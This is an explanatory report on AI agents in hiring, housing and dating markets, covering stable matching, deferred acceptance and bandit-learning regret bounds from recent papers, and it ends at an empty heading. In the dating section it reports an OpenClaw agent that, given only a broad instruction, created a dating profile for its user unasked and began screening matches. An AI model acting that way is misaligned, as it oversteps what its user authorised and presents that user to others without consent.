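# Many AI agents learning at once in hiring, housing and dating markets

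## What is a matching market, and what do AI agents do in one?

In a matching market, people care whom they are matched with, and a match requires both sides to choose each other. Hiring, rental housing and dating are examples. The mathematical study of these markets began in 1962, when David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a short paper on college admissions and the stability of marriage. Much of the theory since then has assumed that people know what they want and act for themselves. Both assumptions now seem less reliable, because job seekers, recruiters and daters have started to hand parts of the work to AI agents. These agents are software that searches, writes, screens or interviews for its users, and it usually has to learn what they like as it goes. In this report, *participant* means the person or organisation seeking a match, and *agent* always means the software.

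### Why price alone does not settle who gets whom

In the wheat market, price almost entirely determines who buys. If buyers want more wheat than farmers have, the price rises until some buyers drop out, and farmers have no reason to care which ones remain.

An employer who advertises a job at $60,000 and receives two hundred applications chooses among the applicants instead of cutting the salary until only one is left. The last one left would probably be the person with the fewest other options, and the employer wants the person who can do the work. Applicants also consider the boss, the hours and the commute as well as the pay. A higher wage attracts more and better applicants, but the employer still has to choose one, and that person has to accept. In principle, every employer could negotiate a separate wage with every applicant until no one wanted to switch, but pay scales and the time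 and effort of negotiating mostly rule that out.

Housing is a mixed case. Selling a house is fairly close to selling wheat, because most sellers take the best offer. Renting is less so, because a landlord with five applicants at the asking rent will often choose on income, references or a hunch about who will look after the place. Social housing and student rooms rent for less than the market rate, and a waiting list or priority rule decides who gets in. Economists have a separate procedure, top trading cycles, for people who already hold homes and want to swap them. In dating, there is no price for a partner.

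### Stable matchings

Take three applicants, A, B and C, and three employers, X, Y and Z, with one job each.

| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | X | Y | Z |
| Applicant B | Y | Z | X |
| Applicant C | Z | X | Y |
| Employer X | B | C | A |
| Employer Y | C | A | B |
| Employer Z | A | B | C |

Everybody would rather have any of the three possible partners than none.

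A *matching* is a list of who is paired with whom, in which nobody has more than one partner. There are six ways to fill all three jobs. One is A-X, B-Z, C-Y. Here C works at Y, C's last choice, and X has hired A, X's last choice, so C and X would both rather be matched with each other. They can drop their partners and sign together, leaving A and Y without partners. A *blocking pair* is two participants who, like C and X, each prefer the other to their current match. A *stable matching* has no blocking pair, and nobody in it would rather be unmatched.

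A matching is stable when no two people have both the wish and the means to undo it. It need not be fair or make people as happy as possible in total. *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (2025), a review of the learning theory, treats stability as what keeps a market from collapsing. If people expect a matching to be undone, they have good reason to make private deals instead.

Gale and Shapley's procedure for finding a stable matching is *deferred acceptance*. With applicants proposing, it runs like this:

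1. Every applicant whom no employer is holding proposes to the highest employer on their list that has not yet rejected them.
2. Each employer compares its new proposals with the one it already holds, keeps the best and rejects the rest.
3. The two steps repeat until a round passes without a rejection. Only then do the held proposals become matches.

In the example, this takes one round. A proposes to X, B to Y and C to Z. Each employer receives only one proposal and holds it, so the result is A-X, B-Y, C-Z. If the employers propose instead, X proposes to B, Y to C and Z to A, which also takes one round and results in A-Z, B-X, C-Y.

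A single round doesn't show what happens when two agents propose to the same partner. If B's list were X, Y, Z instead, A and B would both propose to X, which would hold B and reject A. A would then propose to Y, which would hold A because it has no other proposal, and the run would end with the matches A-Y, B-X and C-Z.

No blocking pair can survive this procedure. Suppose an applicant ends up with one employer but prefers another. Applicants propose in order of preference, so this one must have already proposed to the preferred employer and been rejected for someone that employer liked better. Employers only replace an applicant with one they prefer, so that employer still prefers its current match. The procedure must also end, because no applicant proposes to the same employer twice. With three applicants and three employers, there can be at most nine proposals.

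The original lists have one more stable matching, A-Y, B-Z and C-X, which neither run finds. A would prefer X, B would prefer Y and C would prefer Z, but X ranks A last, Y ranks B last and Z ranks C last, so X, Y and Z would not switch. The other three ways of filling the jobs each contain a blocking pair.

| Stable matching | Every applicant gets their | Every employer gets its | Which run finds it |
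|---|---|---|---|
| A-X, B-Y, C-Z | first choice | third choice | applicants propose |
| A-Y, B-Z, C-X | second choice | second choice | neither |
| A-Z, B-X, C-Y | third choice | first choice | employers propose |

In this example, which side proposes determines who gains. The effect is this large because the two sides' preference lists conflict. In a market with only one stable matching, it makes no difference who proposes. Deferred acceptance always produces the *proposer-optimal stable matching*, which every member of the proposing side likes at least as well as any other stable matching. Each member of the receiving side gets the worst partner they could have in any stable matching.

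The proof for the proposers is by contradiction. An employer is *possible* for an applicant if some stable matching pairs the two. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant, Pat, for whom it is possible, and that this is the first such rejection in the run. The employer rejected Pat to hold Quinn, whom it prefers. Quinn proposes in order of preference and has not yet been rejected by any possible employer, so Quinn prefers this employer to any other employer possible for Quinn. In the stable matching that pairs Pat with the employer, Quinn must therefore be somewhere Quinn likes less. Quinn and the employer would then prefer each other to their matches, which makes them a blocking pair and contradicts the matching's stability. So no proposer is ever rejected by a possible partner.

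You can't quite tell who "proposes" from an ordinary hiring process. A candidate sends a CV to express interest, but the employer normally makes the binding offer, and the candidate decides how long to wait before answering. However, anyone who builds a platform where agents settle matches by this procedure has to choose which side proposes, and the users may never learn which side it was.

### Learning what a match is worth

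So far we have assumed that A knows the ranking X, Y, Z. Suppose instead that A works temporary shifts, has never worked for any of the three employers, and lets an agent choose each day's shift. After each shift, A scores the shift between 0 and 1. The agent learns a little more about the employer it chose, but nothing more about the other two.

This is a *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value and sees only the reward of the option it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines, and researchers call the options arms. The agent has to balance *exploration*, trying an option to learn about it, against *exploitation*, choosing the option that has looked best so far.

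Suppose the true average value of a shift is 0.8 at X, 0.6 at Y and 0.3 at Z, and that over 100 shifts the agent has sent A to X 70 times, to Y 20 times and to Z 10 times. On average, that earns 56 + 12 + 3 = 71, while 100 shifts at X would have earned 80. The difference of 9 is the agent's *regret*, the reward it gave up by not choosing the best option every time. Some regret is unavoidable, because the agent had to try Y and Z to find out that they were worse. The amount depends largely on the *preference gap*, written Δ, which is the smallest difference in value between two options the agent must tell apart. Here the gap is 0.2, between X and Y. The number of trials needed to tell two noisy averages apart grows roughly as 1/Δ², so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of shifts needed.

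Always sending A to the employer with the best average so far would be right in this case, but the agent could settle on Y for good if A's first day at X had happened to go badly. The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule guards against that by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each employer's average. In a common version the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of shifts so far and n is the number at that employer. If the averages observed so far equal the true ones, the sums are as follows.

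| Employer | Shifts | Average score | Bonus | Average plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| Y | 20 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Z | 10 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 1.26 |

The rule picks Y, even though X has a much better record. If the scores at Y keep averaging 0.6, two more shifts there shrink its bonus enough that Z ranks first. Over a long run, the bonuses for Y and Z only just make up for their lower average scores, and X gets a growing share of the shifts.

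So far A has had no competitors, and the options have had no say in who gets them. Sanmay Das and Emir Kamenica added the other side's choices in a 2005 paper on "two-sided bandits" and the dating market. *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* sets out a basic model in which every learner proposes to one option in each round. Each option accepts the proposer it ranks highest, and the rest get a reward of zero. If the agents of A and B both propose to X in the same round and X ranks B higher, X accepts B. This is called a *collision*, and A earns nothing and learns nothing about X. The model usually lets only one side learn and assumes that the other already knows its own ranking. That assumption is optimistic, since the survey's own example of uncertainty is an employer who can't judge workers until they have done some work.

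Competition also changes what the agent should aim at, because A's favourite employer may be one that A could never keep. The theory therefore compares each learner's reward with what a stable partner would have given it, and calls the shortfall *stable regret*. Optimal stable regret uses the learner's best stable partner for this comparison, and pessimal stable regret uses the worst. Suppose A's best stable partner is X and its worst is Z, and A spends all 100 shifts at Y and earns 60. X would have paid 80, so A's optimal regret is 20. Z would have paid 30, so its pessimal regret is minus 30. A guarantee of low pessimal regret may therefore be worth rather little to A, because A can have low pessimal regret and still earn much less than X would have paid.

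Repeated rounds of matching are realistic for temporary shifts and perhaps first dates. They are less realistic for career moves or renting, because nobody takes a hundred jobs or rents twenty flats to see which one suits. In those cases, an agent has to learn from something that requires less commitment than a match, such as a yes or no to a listing, a conversation, or other people's experience.

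### What agents do in hiring

Hiring is the furthest along of the three markets in adopting AI, and employers seem to have more AI tools than job seekers do. Some of these tools are not new. An OECD working paper, *Artificial intelligence and labour market matching*, lists ones that write job descriptions, analyse CVs, schedule interviews and draw up shortlists. The change is that a single product now combines more of these steps.

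LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant is a good example. According to ERE Weekly, LinkedIn opened it to all customers in September 2025 as an addition to its recruiting product. It turns a job description and the recruiter's notes into a list of qualifications, finds members who fit, helps write messages to them, and can ask the recruiter's first screening questions. Other vendors' agents wait for the candidate to make contact. *Multi-Agent AI For Talent Acquisition Arrives* (2026), by the industry analyst Josh Bersin, describes one that can answer thousands of candidates' questions about thousands of jobs and check their qualifications as it does. It appeals to employers partly because they receive so many applications from "job-apply tools", which applicants use to apply in bulk.

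Agents also conduct interviews. Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* describes an experiment in which PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits for other companies, used a voice agent named Anna. More than 70,000 applicants were randomly assigned to a human recruiter, to Anna, or to a choice between the two. Anna disclosed at the start that it was an AI, and a human recruiter made every final decision. The practice appears to have spread well beyond experiments. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports on a poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. It found that 52% of employers were already introducing structured AI interviews, and that the figure rose to 73% when it included those planning to do so within a year. The poll comes from Greenhouse, which sells hiring software and has an interest in the result,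 but AI interviews would no longer be rare even if the true figures were much lower.

Some job seekers' agents do more than fill in forms. The start-up Jack & Jill runs two agents. Jack talks with a job seeker for ten minutes, searches 14 million jobs a day by the company's count, and pitches the person to Jill, which recruits for employers. If the employer is interested, the two humans meet. The company says 130,000 professionals use it. Dex, which raised money in April (Fortune, 2026), also starts with a private conversation with the candidate. Standout, a younger firm, gives each side an agent that vets the other before any introduction, and claimed 100 introductions in the first month in its launch note on Y Combinator. These figures come from the firms themselves, and an introduction may not lead to a hire. But hiring products in which one side's agent deals with the other's are already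 in use, though still on a small scale.

It can be unclear whose side such an agent is on. Jack & Jill tells job seekers that Jack works for them and that their data stays private. It charges them nothing, because employers pay when they hire through Jill. But employers can read in Jack & Jill's *Who is Jill?* that Jill draws on the profile Jack has built up over its conversations. These statements may well be compatible, depending on what goes into the profile. For example, job seekers would want to know whether it includes the lowest salary they told Jack they would take.

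### What agents do in housing

The software renters use seems to search more than it acts on their behalf. Zillow, the American property site, has offered its listings through an app inside ChatGPT since October 2025, so a renter can describe a flat in ordinary words and get listings back. Landlords have software closer to an agent, such as the assistant EliseAI sells to property managers, which answers enquiries and books viewings. It is unclear how many renters have an agent that applies or bargains for them, and housing may not have gone as far as hiring.

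### What agents do in dating

Daters who use AI most commonly have a chatbot draft messages to a possible match and interpret the replies, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. The human still decides whom to write to and sends the messages. *More Evidence Emerges That Dating Is Becoming a Bleak, AI-Powered Office Job* (Pearl, 2026) cites the Guardian's coverage of a survey of 3,000 British singles by the dating company Match Group. In that survey, 39% of respondents, and 66% of Generation Z, had used AI in some form in their dating lives. "In some form" is too broad to show how many people delegate anything that matters.

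The same article describes a couple who discovered, after they got together, that each had been using Claude to help write to the other. No software chose a partner or carried on a conversation unattended, so the man overstated what happened when he said, "Two Claudes were probably just chatting away behind the scenes." Match's head of trust and safety, Yoel Roth, says the company takes a hard line against having "robots talk to each other".

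MoltMatch comes much closer to a real matching market with AI agents in it. Agents on the site swipe, match and send messages for the humans behind them. It grew out of OpenClaw, a tool that lets a language model carry out tasks on a user's accounts. The news agency AFP investigated MoltMatch in February 2026, in a report The Star published as *Hot bots* (2026). Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, had told an OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook, a social network for agents, and other platforms. Although he had not asked it to find him a date, the agent made him a MoltMatch profile and began screening candidates. He thought the profile did not show who he really was. His case supports the reports of agents making dating profiles unasked, at least for one user who had given a very broad instruction.

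A second case from the same report is weaker evidence about agents. The profile ranked third among the site's "most wanted" used photographs of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no AI agent and had never agreed to the use of her pictures. It had nine matches, while Luo had none. A professor AFP consulted thought a human had probably linked an agent to a fake account in her likeness. If so, this was ordinary impersonation fraud that used an agent.

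Some people already pay for AI matchmaking. On the app Known, a user talks to an AI voice for about 15 minutes. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping* (2026) follows Marie Lansley, a San Francisco resident who got a match some weeks after her talk, with a written summary of why the two might suit each other. The man was not her type, and she was not keen on paying the US$15 it cost to meet him. Bumble has announced a similar assistant, Bee, which would learn a user's values and goals in private chats and notify both people when it found a promising match. Bee was still in internal testing in March, according to The Next Web's *Bumble's AI assistant Bee will learn what you want from a relationship* (2026). In August, Bumble (2026) still described its "reimagined" app as a future release and did not mention Bee by name.

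Some AIs on dating apps do not represent a dater. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) covers a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps for American users, where three in four profiles were AI. Those profiles served the studio, and there was no dater behind them for users to match with.

### Three kinds of learning

Vendors say that nearly all these products learn. They use the word for at least three different things, and the bandit theory fits some of them better than others.

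**Learning one user's tastes.** Jack shows a job seeker some listings, takes a yes or a no to each, and adjusts the next batch. Hiring Assistant does the same for recruiters. In SHRM's *LinkedIn Debuts AI Agent to Streamline Recruiting Tasks*, a LinkedIn executive describes it as continuously learning each recruiter's preferences from feedback on candidates. These are the closest real products to the agent that chose A's shifts. But a job seeker who says yes to a listing is guessing about a job they have not done. If job seekers are systematically wrong about what they will enjoy, an agent can become very good at predicting their answers without getting better at finding them the right job.

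**Learning across many users.** A company can also pool its users' experiences and train a shared model on them. This largely answers the objection that nobody takes a hundred jobs, because the model can learn from a hundred people who take one each. If A is miserable at X, the shared model can lower X's estimated value for B, who has never been there. This helps if A and B have similar tastes but misleads if they don't, and it would mislead badly in the three-by-three example, where no two applicants have the same favourite. Because one update reaches every user's agent at once, the agents are no longer the separate learners that the basic model assumes. Outsiders often can't tell how much pooling goes on. The Next Web noted that Bumble had published no detailed account of how Bee would use people's conversations to train models.

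**Adapting within a conversation.** A language model can change its behaviour during a chat without any change to its parameters, the numbers set by training, because the earlier conversation is part of the text from which it produces its next reply. For example, when Lansley told Known's AI voice that she wanted a serious relationship, its reply took up her age and her divorce. This adaptation is lost when a new conversation starts, unless the software has saved notes and adds them to the model's input. Such notes let the same unchanged model build up a picture of one user over months. If an agent has no notes and X turns it away on Monday, it has no record of the rejection on Tuesday and may well propose to X again. The regret guarantees don't cover such an agent, since they all depend on a running record of the rewards from each option.

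## Can a platform find a stable matching while its users' agents are still learning?

In theory, a platform can find a stable matching while agents are still learning, as long as the same people can match repeatedly. It collects a ranking from every agent, runs deferred acceptance on the rankings, lets everyone try their match, and repeats this as the agents learn. The difficulty is the number of repetitions required.

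The idea dates from 2005, when Das and Kamenica, in *Two-Sided Bandits and the Dating Market*, simulated five men and five women who could date for 30,000 rounds. At the start nobody knew how much they would enjoy anyone's company, and each date gave both people a noisy score. All the women had the same true ranking of the men, and all the men had the same true ranking of the women, so the only stable matching paired the best man with the best woman, the second-best with the second-best, and so on. The daters mostly chose whoever had looked best so far, and chose at random less often over time.

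In one version, a central matchmaker collected everyone's current ranking each round and ran deferred acceptance with the women proposing. Two other versions had no matchmaker, and each woman asked out one man per round. The table gives the share of 500 simulated markets that settled on the stable matching.

| How dates came about | Least exploration | Most exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Central matchmaker | 100% | 100% |
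| Men saw all their offers before choosing | 32% | 99.8% |
| Men had to answer each offer at once | 5% | 22% |

Out-of-date beliefs about who would say yes caused more of the failures than noisy scores did. When Das and Kamenica made the noise four times as large, the share of stable outcomes fell only from 66% to 60% in the version where men saw all their offers. In one run, the second-best man started out with the best woman and turned everyone else down, so the other women stopped asking him. The best woman then moved on to the best man, and the second-best man ended up with the lowest-ranked woman. A matchmaker largely removes this problem. A woman can rank the second-best man first at no risk, because if he rejects her, deferred acceptance goes on to her next choice in the same round.

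### The basic model

A simulation of ten people with identical tastes is a very easy case. In *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets*, Liu, Mania and Jordan (2019) proved results for any set of preferences. Their model has N *players*, whose agents are learning, and K *arms*, which already know how they rank the players. There are at least as many arms as players. One example is an online labour market such as Upwork, where the players are employers with a steady stream of similar tasks and the arms are freelancers.

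In every round, the agents send rankings to the platform, and the platform gives each player one arm. Each player's agent then sees a reward, which is the arm's true average value to that player plus some noise. The noise can be spread about as widely as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which is a lot if scores run from 0 to 1. Agents don't see each other's rewards.

Write μᵢ(a) for the true value of arm a to player i, and Xᵢ(t) for the reward player i gets in round t. Over T rounds, the two kinds of stable regret are:

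- Optimal regret: T · μᵢ(best stable partner) − E[Xᵢ(1) + … + Xᵢ(T)]
- Pessimal regret: T · μᵢ(worst stable partner) − E[Xᵢ(1) + … + Xᵢ(T)]

E stands for the expected value. If regret grows in proportion to T, the player keeps losing the same amount per round, but if it grows only like log T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

### Explore first, then commit

The simpler of the two methods Liu and colleagues analysed is *explore-then-commit*:

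1. For the first hK rounds, the platform rotates the players through the arms, so that every player tries every arm h times and there are no collisions.
2. Each agent ranks the arms by their average reward so far and sends the ranking to the platform.
3. The platform runs deferred acceptance once, with the players proposing, and keeps the resulting matching for all the remaining rounds.

The agents do not need to get their whole rankings right. As long as no agent ranks a worse arm above its player's best stable partner, every player gets a partner at least as good as their best stable one. Mixing up two arms that are both worse than the best stable partner does no harm.

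The bound on player i's optimal regret is

h · Σⱼ Δᵢⱼ + (T − hK) · Δᵢ,max · NK · exp(−hΔ²/4).

Here Δᵢⱼ is what player i loses per round with arm j instead of its best stable partner, and Δᵢ,max is the largest of those losses. Δ is the smallest positive such loss for any player in the market. The first term is the regret from exploration. The second is the regret from committing to a bad matching, multiplied by an upper bound on the probability of doing so. Doubling h doubles the first term but squares the exponential factor in the second, so a factor of 0.1 becomes 0.01. With h at about (4/Δ²) · ln(1 + TΔ²N/4), optimal regret is of order K log T/Δ².

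To choose h this way, the platform has to know T and Δ before it starts. It may well know T if it is planning a season of shifts, but Δ depends on the values that the agents are trying to learn. *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* describes a later method that has the same order of regret and doesn't require knowing Δ in advance. Players explore until all of them are confident of their rankings, and only then run deferred acceptance.

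A problem that is harder to avoid is that Δ is a property of the whole market, not of each player. Suppose there are two players, p1 and p2, and two arms, a1 and a2, both of which prefer p1. Player p1 likes a1 slightly more than a2, while p2 likes a2 much more than a1. If p1's agent ranks the arms the wrong way round, p1 takes a2 and is barely worse off, but p2 is left with a1 for the rest of the market and is much worse off. To protect p2, the platform has to keep exploring until p1's agent can tell which arm p1 prefers, even though the difference barely matters to p1.

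### Updating the matching every round

Explore-then-commit also sends agents to arms they already know to be bad. *Centralised UCB* has no separate exploration phase and doesn't require anyone to know T or Δ. In each round, every agent ranks the arms by their UCB scores, including the bonus, and the platform runs deferred acceptance on those rankings.

Liu and colleagues proved that each player's *pessimal* regret is then of order NK log T/Δ², where Δ is now the smallest difference between any two arms for any player. For the proof, suppose that in some round the matching is unstable because player j is matched with arm b, but j and arm a would both rather be matched with each other. The platform's matching was stable for the lists it received, and arm a's list was correct, so j's agent must have wrongly ranked b above a. But j spends that round with b, which gives j's agent another reward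 from b and makes b's bonus smaller. After roughly 6 log T/Δ² such rounds, b drops below a. Summing over all combinations of player and arms gives the bound.

Any mistake that makes the matching unstable also produces the data that corrects the mistake. Some mistakes leave the matching stable, and the argument does not cover those.

### How one mistake can cost two other players

Liu and colleagues give an example with three players and three arms.

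| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player p1 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| Player p2 | a2 | a1 | a3 |
| Player p3 | a3 | a1 | a2 |
| Arm a1 | p2 | p3 | p1 |
| Arm a2 | p1 | p2 | p3 |
| Arm a3 | p3 | p1 | p2 |

With correct lists, each player proposes to a different arm, and all three get their first choice. Now suppose p3 has had a few unusually good rounds with a1, and p3's agent wrongly ranks the arms a1, a3, a2. Deferred acceptance goes like this:

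1. p1 and p3 both propose to a1, and p2 proposes to a2. Arm a1 prefers p3 and rejects p1.
2. p1 proposes to a2, which prefers p1 and rejects p2.
3. p2 proposes to a1, which prefers p2 and rejects p3.
4. p3 proposes to a3, which is free.

The result is p1 with a2, p2 with a1 and p3 with a3. Player p3 gets its true favourite, and the only effect of its agent's mistake is that p1 and p2 lose theirs. Since p3 did not get a1, its agent learns nothing new about a1 and submits the same wrong list in the next round. The problem gets worse over time, because the bonus for an arm grows slowly while the agent doesn't try it.

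The matching is stable because a1 and a2 each have their favourite player, so neither would leave. Players p1 and p2 have their worst stable partners, so their pessimal regret does not grow, but their optimal regret grows by a fixed amount every round.

Liu and colleagues write that p3 will never correct the mistake. That is true as long as p1 and p2 submit their correct lists, but under UCB they occasionally submit wrong ones. If p1's bonus for a3 briefly lifts a3 above a2, p1 ends up with a3 and p3 gets a round with a1. These rounds become rarer over time, however, and in the paper's simulation of this market the optimal regret of p1 and p2 still grew in proportion to time.

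Explore-then-commit avoids this problem because it makes p3 try a1 even if p3 could never keep it. A platform that lets agents explore only through their own rankings may therefore settle on a stable matching that is needlessly bad for some users, and the agent that causes this has no reason to fix it.

### When both sides are learning

If employers are learning as well as workers, deferred acceptance may produce a matching that turns out to have a blocking pair once the agents know more. The algorithm needs complete rankings, so the platform has to choose an order for any options an agent can't yet rank.

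Basu (2025), in *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability*, addresses this by requiring a stronger property. A matching is *super-stable* if it is stable however the undecided comparisons turn out. Suppose players p1 and p2 know nothing yet about arms a1 and a2, but a1 prefers p1 and a2 prefers p2. Matching p1 with a1 and p2 with a2 is super-stable because each arm has its favourite player and will not leave, whatever the players learn later.

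In Basu's method, each agent, on both sides, keeps a range of plausible values for each possible partner. It reports that one partner is better than another only when their ranges do not overlap. The platform then looks for a super-stable matching. If there is one, the platform uses it for that round. If there isn't, the platform moves to the next matching in a rotation that eventually pairs everyone with everyone. For N participants on one side and K on the other, with N no larger than K, the expected number of rounds with an unstable matching is at most

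K + 2π²NK/3 + 96K ln T/Δ_A².

The bound assumes values between 0 and 1, no ties and independent noise. Every set of comparisons that would be enough to guarantee a stable matching has a smallest difference in value. The *admissible gap*, Δ_A, is the largest of these smallest differences, so it measures how hard the easiest sufficient set is to learn.

Basu gives an example where this makes a very large difference. With one choice of numbers, each player values one arm at 0.95, another at 0.90, and all the rest at about 0.05. The arm worth 0.90 ranks that player last. The agent would need a great many rounds to tell 0.95 from 0.90, but it doesn't have to, because the player can't get the second arm anyway. The ordinary preference gap is at most 0.05, while the admissible gap is about 0.85. Because the bound depends on the square of the gap, using the admissible gap makes its main term almost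 300 times smaller.

A super-stable matching is guaranteed to be stable, but it may not be the stable matching the players would like most. In the two-by-two example, p1 might turn out to prefer a2 and p2 to prefer a1. Swapping partners would then also give a stable matching, and both players would prefer it. In *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching under Two-Sided Uncertainty*, Athanasopoulos, George and Dimitrakakis (2026) therefore stop only when a matching is proposer-optimal however the undecided comparisons turn out. In this example, learning that p1 prefers a1 is enough.

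Athanasopoulos and colleagues show that, with K participants on one side and N on the other, trying every pair equally often finds the proposer-optimal stable matching with probability at least 1 − δ after on the order of max(K, N) · log(KN/δ)/Δ_F² rounds. Δ_F is an admissible gap like Basu's, but for the proposer-optimal matching. The platform would have to know Δ_F to decide how often to try each pair, which they consider unrealistic. Their practical method does not need Δ_F. It stops trying a pair once further trials of that pair would resolve no remaining uncertainty, and ends the search once the uncertainty that remains cannot change the matching. On random markets with up to 20 participants a side, it needed far fewer rounds than equal sampling and found the correct matching in every run. If the platform then commits to that matching, the number of rounds spent in any other matching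 grows only like log T. This overcomes the main weakness of centralised UCB, even though both sides are learning.

All these methods assume that agents honestly report what they have learned and can score each match. In *Islands of Stability*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use super-stability as a stopping rule when agents get only noisy comparisons between two options. Comparisons are closer to what a job seeker can provide, since it is easier to say which of two jobs was better than to score each one.

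### Fewer samples, at a price

If one side already knows its preferences, the platform can save a lot of exploration by having that side propose. Hosseini, Roy and Zhang (2024), in *Putting Gale & Shapley to Work*, study a method where the arms, which know their rankings, propose to the players, which are still learning theirs. A player with a single proposal has nothing to decide. When a second proposal arrives, the player tries both arms until its agent can tell which is better, then rejects the other. Players spend no time trying arms that never propose to them.

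Suppose the three employers in the first section's example know how they rank the three applicants, and the employers propose. Every applicant then gets exactly one proposal, so the platform finds a stable matching before any applicant has learned anything, but that matching gives every applicant their last choice.

That case is extreme, but the effect generally runs in the same direction. Trying every pair equally takes on the order of NK/Δ² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With arms proposing, Hosseini and colleagues replace NK with the number of pairs in which the arm likes the player at least as well as its own final partner, counting only players whom some arm prefers to its final partner. That number is at most NK − N + 1 and can be zero. In their simulations with 20 players and 20 arms, the method reached stable matchings more often than equal sampling did. However, it always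 aims for the stable matching that is worst for the players, who are the ones learning. A platform could therefore truthfully advertise fast, stable matches while giving job seekers the stable matching that is worst for them.

A coordinator does not have to favour either side. Hosseini and Zhang (2024), in *Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, look for the stable matching with the highest total value, or the one best for the worst-off participant. In their example, four players and four arms have four stable matchings.

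| Stable matching | Value to each player | Value to each arm | Total | Lowest individual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for players | 3.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Best for the worst-off | 2.5 | 1.7 or 1.8 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Highest total | 1.5 | 3.0 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Best for arms | 0.5 | 3.5 | 16 | 0.5 |

Either compromise looks much fairer than the matchings deferred acceptance would find. However, the platform must now know *how much* each person likes each partner, on a scale that means the same thing for everybody. Hosseini and Zhang show that the platform can pick the wrong matching even when every ranking is correct, because small errors in the values can change the totals. They use explore-then-commit in repeated cycles with increasingly long commitment periods, and regret again grows roughly like log T. It is doubtful that one dater's 0.7 represents the same strength of preference as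 another's, and more exploration would not settle that.

### Interviews before matching

In the work described so far, agents learn about a partner only by matching with them. In *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews*, Mirfakhar, Wang and colleagues (2026) let each of n job seekers interview with two of m firms in every round before applying to one of them. An interview here can be any light contact, such as a profile view, a screening call or a trial task, and it gives both sides a noisy signal of how good the match would be.

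In the version with a coordinator, the platform runs deferred acceptance each round on everyone's current estimates to give each job seeker a target firm. The job seeker interviews with the target and one other firm, chosen in rotation, and applies only to the target. Even when both sides are unsure of their preferences, each job seeker's optimal regret is of order nm²/Δ². This does not depend on T, so the total expected loss stays below a fixed ceiling however long the market runs.

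The reason is that exploration no longer uses up matches. Without interviews, an agent gives up a round with a good firm each time it checks a doubtful one, and it has to keep checking, though less and less often. These repeated checks produce the log T. With interviews, every job seeker gets a fresh signal about every firm at least once every m rounds. The probability that some ranking is still wrong therefore falls exponentially with time, and the expected number of rounds with a wrong ranking stays finite however long the market runs.

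This result seems a good fit for AI agents, which need few resources to hold a preliminary conversation. But Mirfakhar and colleagues assume that interviews are free and that an interview is exactly as informative as a round of the match itself, because both draw from the same distribution. A job seeker would have to learn as much from a twenty-minute call as from a day at work. Real interviews may also be wrong in a consistent direction, for example by favouring people who talk well. Repeating an interview averages out random noise but does not reduce a consistent error.

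### How many rounds do people have?

Suppose a market has 20 participants on each side, values between 0 and 1, a preference gap of 0.1, and 10,000 rounds. If each round is a daily shift, 10,000 rounds take more than 27 years. The table shows the formulas' results for these numbers, omitting constants, using 0.1 for every kind of gap, and allowing a 10% chance of error where a formula needs one.

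| Method | Who is learning | What it finds | Order of the bound | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit, Liu and colleagues | players | players' best stable matching | K log T/Δ² | 18,400 |
| Centralised UCB, Liu and colleagues | players | some stable matching | NK log T/Δ² | 368,000 |
| Super-stability, Basu | both sides | some stable matching | K log T/Δ_A² | 18,400 |
| Equal sampling, Athanasopoulos and colleagues | both sides | proposers' best stable matching | max(K, N) log(KN/δ)/Δ_F² | 16,600 |
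| Two interviews a round, Mirfakhar and colleagues | both sides | job seekers' best stable matching | nm²/Δ² | 800,000 |

All of these numbers are larger than 10,000. Each round is worth at most 1, so a player who got nothing in 10,000 rounds would lose at most 10,000. A guarantee that the loss is no more than about 18,400 is therefore useless over that many rounds. The interview bound does not grow with time, but it is larger than any loss a person could accumulate in a lifetime.

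This still holds when the constants are included. Scores between 0 and 1 have at most half the noise that the theorem for explore-then-commit allows. Even after correcting for that, the theorem's recommended h is about 760 trials of each arm, or 15,200 rounds of exploration before the platform commits. In Basu's favourable example, where the admissible gap is about 0.85, the full bound with 20 on each side still allows about 27,000 unstable rounds, more than the 10,000 rounds in the run. A gap of 0.1 is also a generous assumption. If an agent had to rank all 20 options, with values between 0 and 1, at least two adjacent options would differ by no more than 1/19, or about 0.05.

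These are upper bounds, and actual losses are often much smaller. But loose bounds don't fully explain the difficulty. In *Optimal Algorithms for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, Pagare, Bandyopadhyay and Juneja (2025) study markets with only one stable matching. They derive lower bounds on the number of samples any method needs to identify that matching with a given reliability, and these bounds are also high when the options are close in value. They also consider algorithms that keep changing people's partners often impractical, and prefer to identify a good match quickly and then offer a longer contract.

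Small markets with clear differences look much better. With three players, three employers, a gap of 0.2 and 1,000 shifts, the same calculation gives about 360 shifts of exploration. That is a lot, but a temp agency could manage it. So could an employer who gives freelancers thousands of similar small tasks, which is the case Liu, Mania and Jordan had in mind. The theory seems to suit this kind of employer best.

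It suits dating much less well. In *Learning in the Marriage Market*, Antler, Bird and Fershtman model dating as exclusive, so while a couple finds out whether they are compatible, neither can meet anyone more promising. People learn more from longer relationships but have time for fewer of them.

A central platform would also have to assign everyone's partner in every round. *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* notes that this is rarely possible in practice, which is why most research now does without a coordinator. LinkedIn, for example, can suggest a candidate to a recruiter, but it can't place the candidate in the job to test the match.

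### Pooling experience across users

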